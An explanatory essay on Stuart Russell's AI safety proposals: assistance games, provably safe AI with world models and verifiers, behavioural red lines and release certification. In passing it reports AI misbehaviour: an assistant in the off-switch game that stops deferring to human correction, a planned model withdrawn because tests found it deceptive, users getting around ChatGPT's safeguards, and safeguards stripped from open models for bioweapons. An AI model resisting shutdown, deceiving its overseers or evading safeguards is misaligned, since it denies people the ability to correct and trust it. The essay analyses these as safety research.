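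In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responds to readers who thought he wanted to give every machine the same values. He says that nobody he knows in alignment research believes in a single universal set of values to put into machines, and that he regards trying to give them "values" and "ethics" as dangerous. He still proposes, as he did in 2019, that machines should learn what people want.

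Russell repeated the proposal to a wider audience in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, adding policy questions to the case but no new proof. Two of the four lectures were about autonomous weapons and the future of work, and the last returned to machines that are uncertain about human preferences.

### Machines built from parts that people understand

Russell later began to argue for "well-founded" AI, meaning systems assembled from components with a definite meaning, so that engineers can work out what the whole system will do from what its parts do. A large neural network, by contrast, contains billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody knows what most of them do.

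Probabilistic programs, the kind of component he has in mind, can make random choices and also work backwards from a result to its likely causes. For example, a short program might specify that a visitor has a 70% chance of preferring coffee to tea, that visitors who prefer coffee ask for it 90% of the time, and that those who prefer tea ask for coffee 20% of the time. If a visitor asks for coffee, the program calculates a probability of about 91% that they prefer it. An engineer can read each of the three assumptions and correct any that are wrong.

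This addresses Rohin Shah's objection that an assistance game describes how a machine should behave but not how to make training produce such a machine. If engineers write the part that holds the machine's beliefs about people, they know that the machine has such beliefs and where to find them. But developers would have to give up the method that produced every leading language model, or at least surround it with other components. No well-founded system has matched those models' general abilities.

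In an interview published in January (Handelsblatt, 2026), Russell described the newer reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that search through many possible steps. This design moves towards separate components, but its language model is as hard to understand as before.

### From the machine's motives to its effects

Russell co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) with 16 others, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper proposes proving what a machine's actions will do to the world. Such a proof would hold whatever the machine is trying to do, whereas the argument for safety in an assistance game starts from the machine's objective.

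Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the machine's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the machine, or each of its outputs, against the specification, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose a coffee machine's specification allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that a brew floods the counter. In the world model, the water valve sticks open once in 1,000 brews, and the sensor that should then cut off the water independently fails once in 50 times. A flood requires both faults, so its probability is one in 50,000 and the verifier approves the brew. The calculation would be the same if the machine's objective were to flood the counter, as long as it could act only through the valve and the model described the valve correctly.

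Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A weak version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

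On this scale, the raters in RLHF are close to the weak version of a specification. The most ambitious specification is the complete statement of human wishes that Russell has always said people can rarely write. The proposal is practical only because a useful specification can be much less complete. For instance, it can forbid a machine that makes DNA from producing certain pathogens without defining the machine's purpose.

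Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a machine be able to satisfy its specification completely. King Midas's wish for gold had no upper limit, so there was always more to make. If a specification instead sets a limit on floods during brewing, a machine that meets the limit gains nothing by reducing floods further.

The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues answers some of the critics better than anything in the assistance game itself. A separate verifier could block the plan made by Carey's assistant with the sign error, provided the world model or the specification did not contain the same mistake. Carey had asked for a small shutdown module that engineers could verify, and Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a provable kill switch among the projects researchers could attempt soon. Their approach also doesn't depend on how developers made the AI system, so in principle it could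 apply to a language model that nobody understands.

However, the proof shows only that the machine is "safe", in the sense that certain bad things are unlikely. This is a weaker property than "beneficial", which meant that people get nearly as much of what they want as the machine could give them. For example, a coffee machine that never makes coffee meets the limit on floods but is not beneficial.

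"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" presents the assistance game as one possible source of a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a natural requirement within such a game would be that the machine is provably beneficial to the human. They add that the world model would then need assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and that many of the known problems with learning rewards would apply, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and work by Abate and Skalse, who is a co-author of the paper. Russell also co-authored the paper, which accepts these critics' theorems and treats the assistance game as an option, although he had earlier presented it as the foundation.

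### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

The main objection to the approach is that people may not be able to build a good enough world model. Suppose that once in 2,000 brews, a power cut leaves the coffee machine's valve open and disables the sensor. If the world model doesn't include power cuts, floods will happen at least five times as often as the specification allows, even though the proof contains no mistake. Attackers have already broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

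Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include doubt about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one action a minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.9% over a day but only about 59% over a year. The true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm. Still, the guarantee weakens quickly in long tasks, and someone has to justify the value of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. They also propose monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong.

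Proponents also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, accurate world models must be too. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

The last reply gives a sound reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them. The argument from dangerous AI has a gap, because such a system might know how the world works in a form that no person can read or check. A plan to seize control also needs only one route to work, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every route the machine might take.

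People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They note that an accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level abilities in every area. They propose listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the machine to be safe for each of them. Nobody then has to predict which one the person will choose, but the requirement could be too strict for a chatbot. Almost any advice could lead to harm if the set includes every foolish way of acting on it, and if the set leaves some of these out, somebody has to decide which ones.

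Specifications are also difficult to write for the same kind of system. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier needs a definition of harm and a world model detailed enough to predict how the advice would affect people's lives. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid the need for such a detailed model, but would require finding out what the chatbot believes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

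The paper was more optimistic about the verifier, because AI systems could learn to write proofs that a computer checks. AI systems have since become far better at writing such proofs, which leaves the world model and the specification as the main obstacles. Both involve knowledge about people, as did the human model and the prior in the assistance game.

The approach already works in narrower settings. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and can prove that a robot will avoid collisions under stated conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues want researchers to start with such tasks and to keep using tests and other methods alongside proofs.

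### Proof of safety as a condition of release

Russell wants the law to require companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. In the Handelsblatt interview, he admitted that it is hard to say what this means for AI. It is fairly easy for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. But people can use a general AI system in countless ways, and it can also do harm in countless ways.

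Russell therefore proposes "behavioural red lines", specific things that no AI system may ever do. His examples are copying itself without human permission, pretending to be a human, and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Red lines are a kind of safety specification that politicians and the public can understand. They are also objectives that people fix in advance, which partly conflicts with his criticism of the standard model. The conflict is limited because a prohibition doesn't give the machine something to maximise, and a badly drawn one usually fails to cover some harmful behaviour without driving the machine towards disaster.

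Red lines do not meet Russell's own test for effective rules, however. He told Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction the acceptable level is probably zero. A machine could respect all three of his red lines and still do enormous harm by pursuing a badly stated objective. Red lines might help more indirectly, because a developer would have to understand a language model far better than anyone does now to prove that it will never copy itself, and that understanding would be useful against other dangers.

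Testing cannot easily replace the missing proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If regulators insisted on proof, they would therefore block the most capable systems until somebody found a new method. Russell told Handelsblatt that a public letter he had supported calling for a halt to AGI development was not meant as a ban. He said it asked developers to wait until they knew how to make AGI safe, in a way that convinced scientists and that the public broadly accepted. Until then, the practical effect would be the same as a ban.

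In the same interview, Russell says that he and his colleagues have some first answers and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people. He also says that if companies reached AGI soon, nobody would know how to control it. These claims are compatible if the framework applies only to machines that engineers design around it from the start. In a 2026 podcast recounted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that people might live with such machines indefinitely and even flourish. He adds that most people he talks to think AI will now escape control before researchers can learn to control it.

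Stuart Russell directs much of his effort at governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this a dereliction of duty (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He believed that the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to stop racing, but that any who stopped alone would lose out to competitors and be dismissed by investors. A better design for AI does not solve that problem, since a company that adopted a slower and safer design would face the same pressure.

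Russell also makes this case as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in 2025. In September 2026 he criticised a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development and give safety research more time. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Russell's comments in *The Guardian*, he argued that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. He made a comparison with aviation, where airlines can use a new aircraft only after it passes every test and the government certifies it, even if that takes more than a year. On a closer reading, he found some common ground with Amodei.

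The aircraft comparison settles who has to show that a system is safe, and when, but not what the certificate should cover. Russell had identified that last question in January as the difference between aircraft and AI.

### Regretting "alignment"

In early October 2026, Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a fuller account of the interview. Russell said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people had come to think that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He called that goal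 unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to work by itself, and he again asked for compulsory government certification before release.

Since 2016, Russell has based his programme on machines that do not know exactly what people want. He now regrets only a word that hides this uncertainty, although the headline could suggest that he had given up on the programme.

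The remarks do bear on the dispute about deference. The perfectly aligned machine that Russell calls unattainable resembles the assistant in Yudkowsky's objection, which has learned all it can and no longer needs to listen. If people's wishes keep changing, the assistant will always have more to learn and so a reason to pay attention to them, which partly answers Yudkowsky. But the off-switch game showed that an assistant can stop deferring to a fallible person long before it knows everything, while it is still uncertain and imperfectly aligned.

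Certification protects in a different way, because it doesn't require the machine to accept correction. A regulator can refuse to approve a machine if tests or proofs show before release that it resists shutdown. OpenAI's decision is an example of a developer stopping a model without a regulator, on the evidence of tests alone.

In November, Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, should put humanity's interests before the individual user's (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). The original game had only one human, so this conflict didn't arise. The new rule would help when a user wants something dangerous, but it also gives the machine a reason to overrule its user based on its own estimate of what humanity wants, which also depends on a prior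 and a human model.

Russell's most urgent warning in that interview was about people who remove the safeguards from freely available models and use them to make biological weapons. Since nobody can recall such software once it has spread, he suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into the chips that run it. The lock addresses the problem of deliberate misuse, which *Human Compatible* had left unsolved, and does not depend on the machine being uncertain about what people want.
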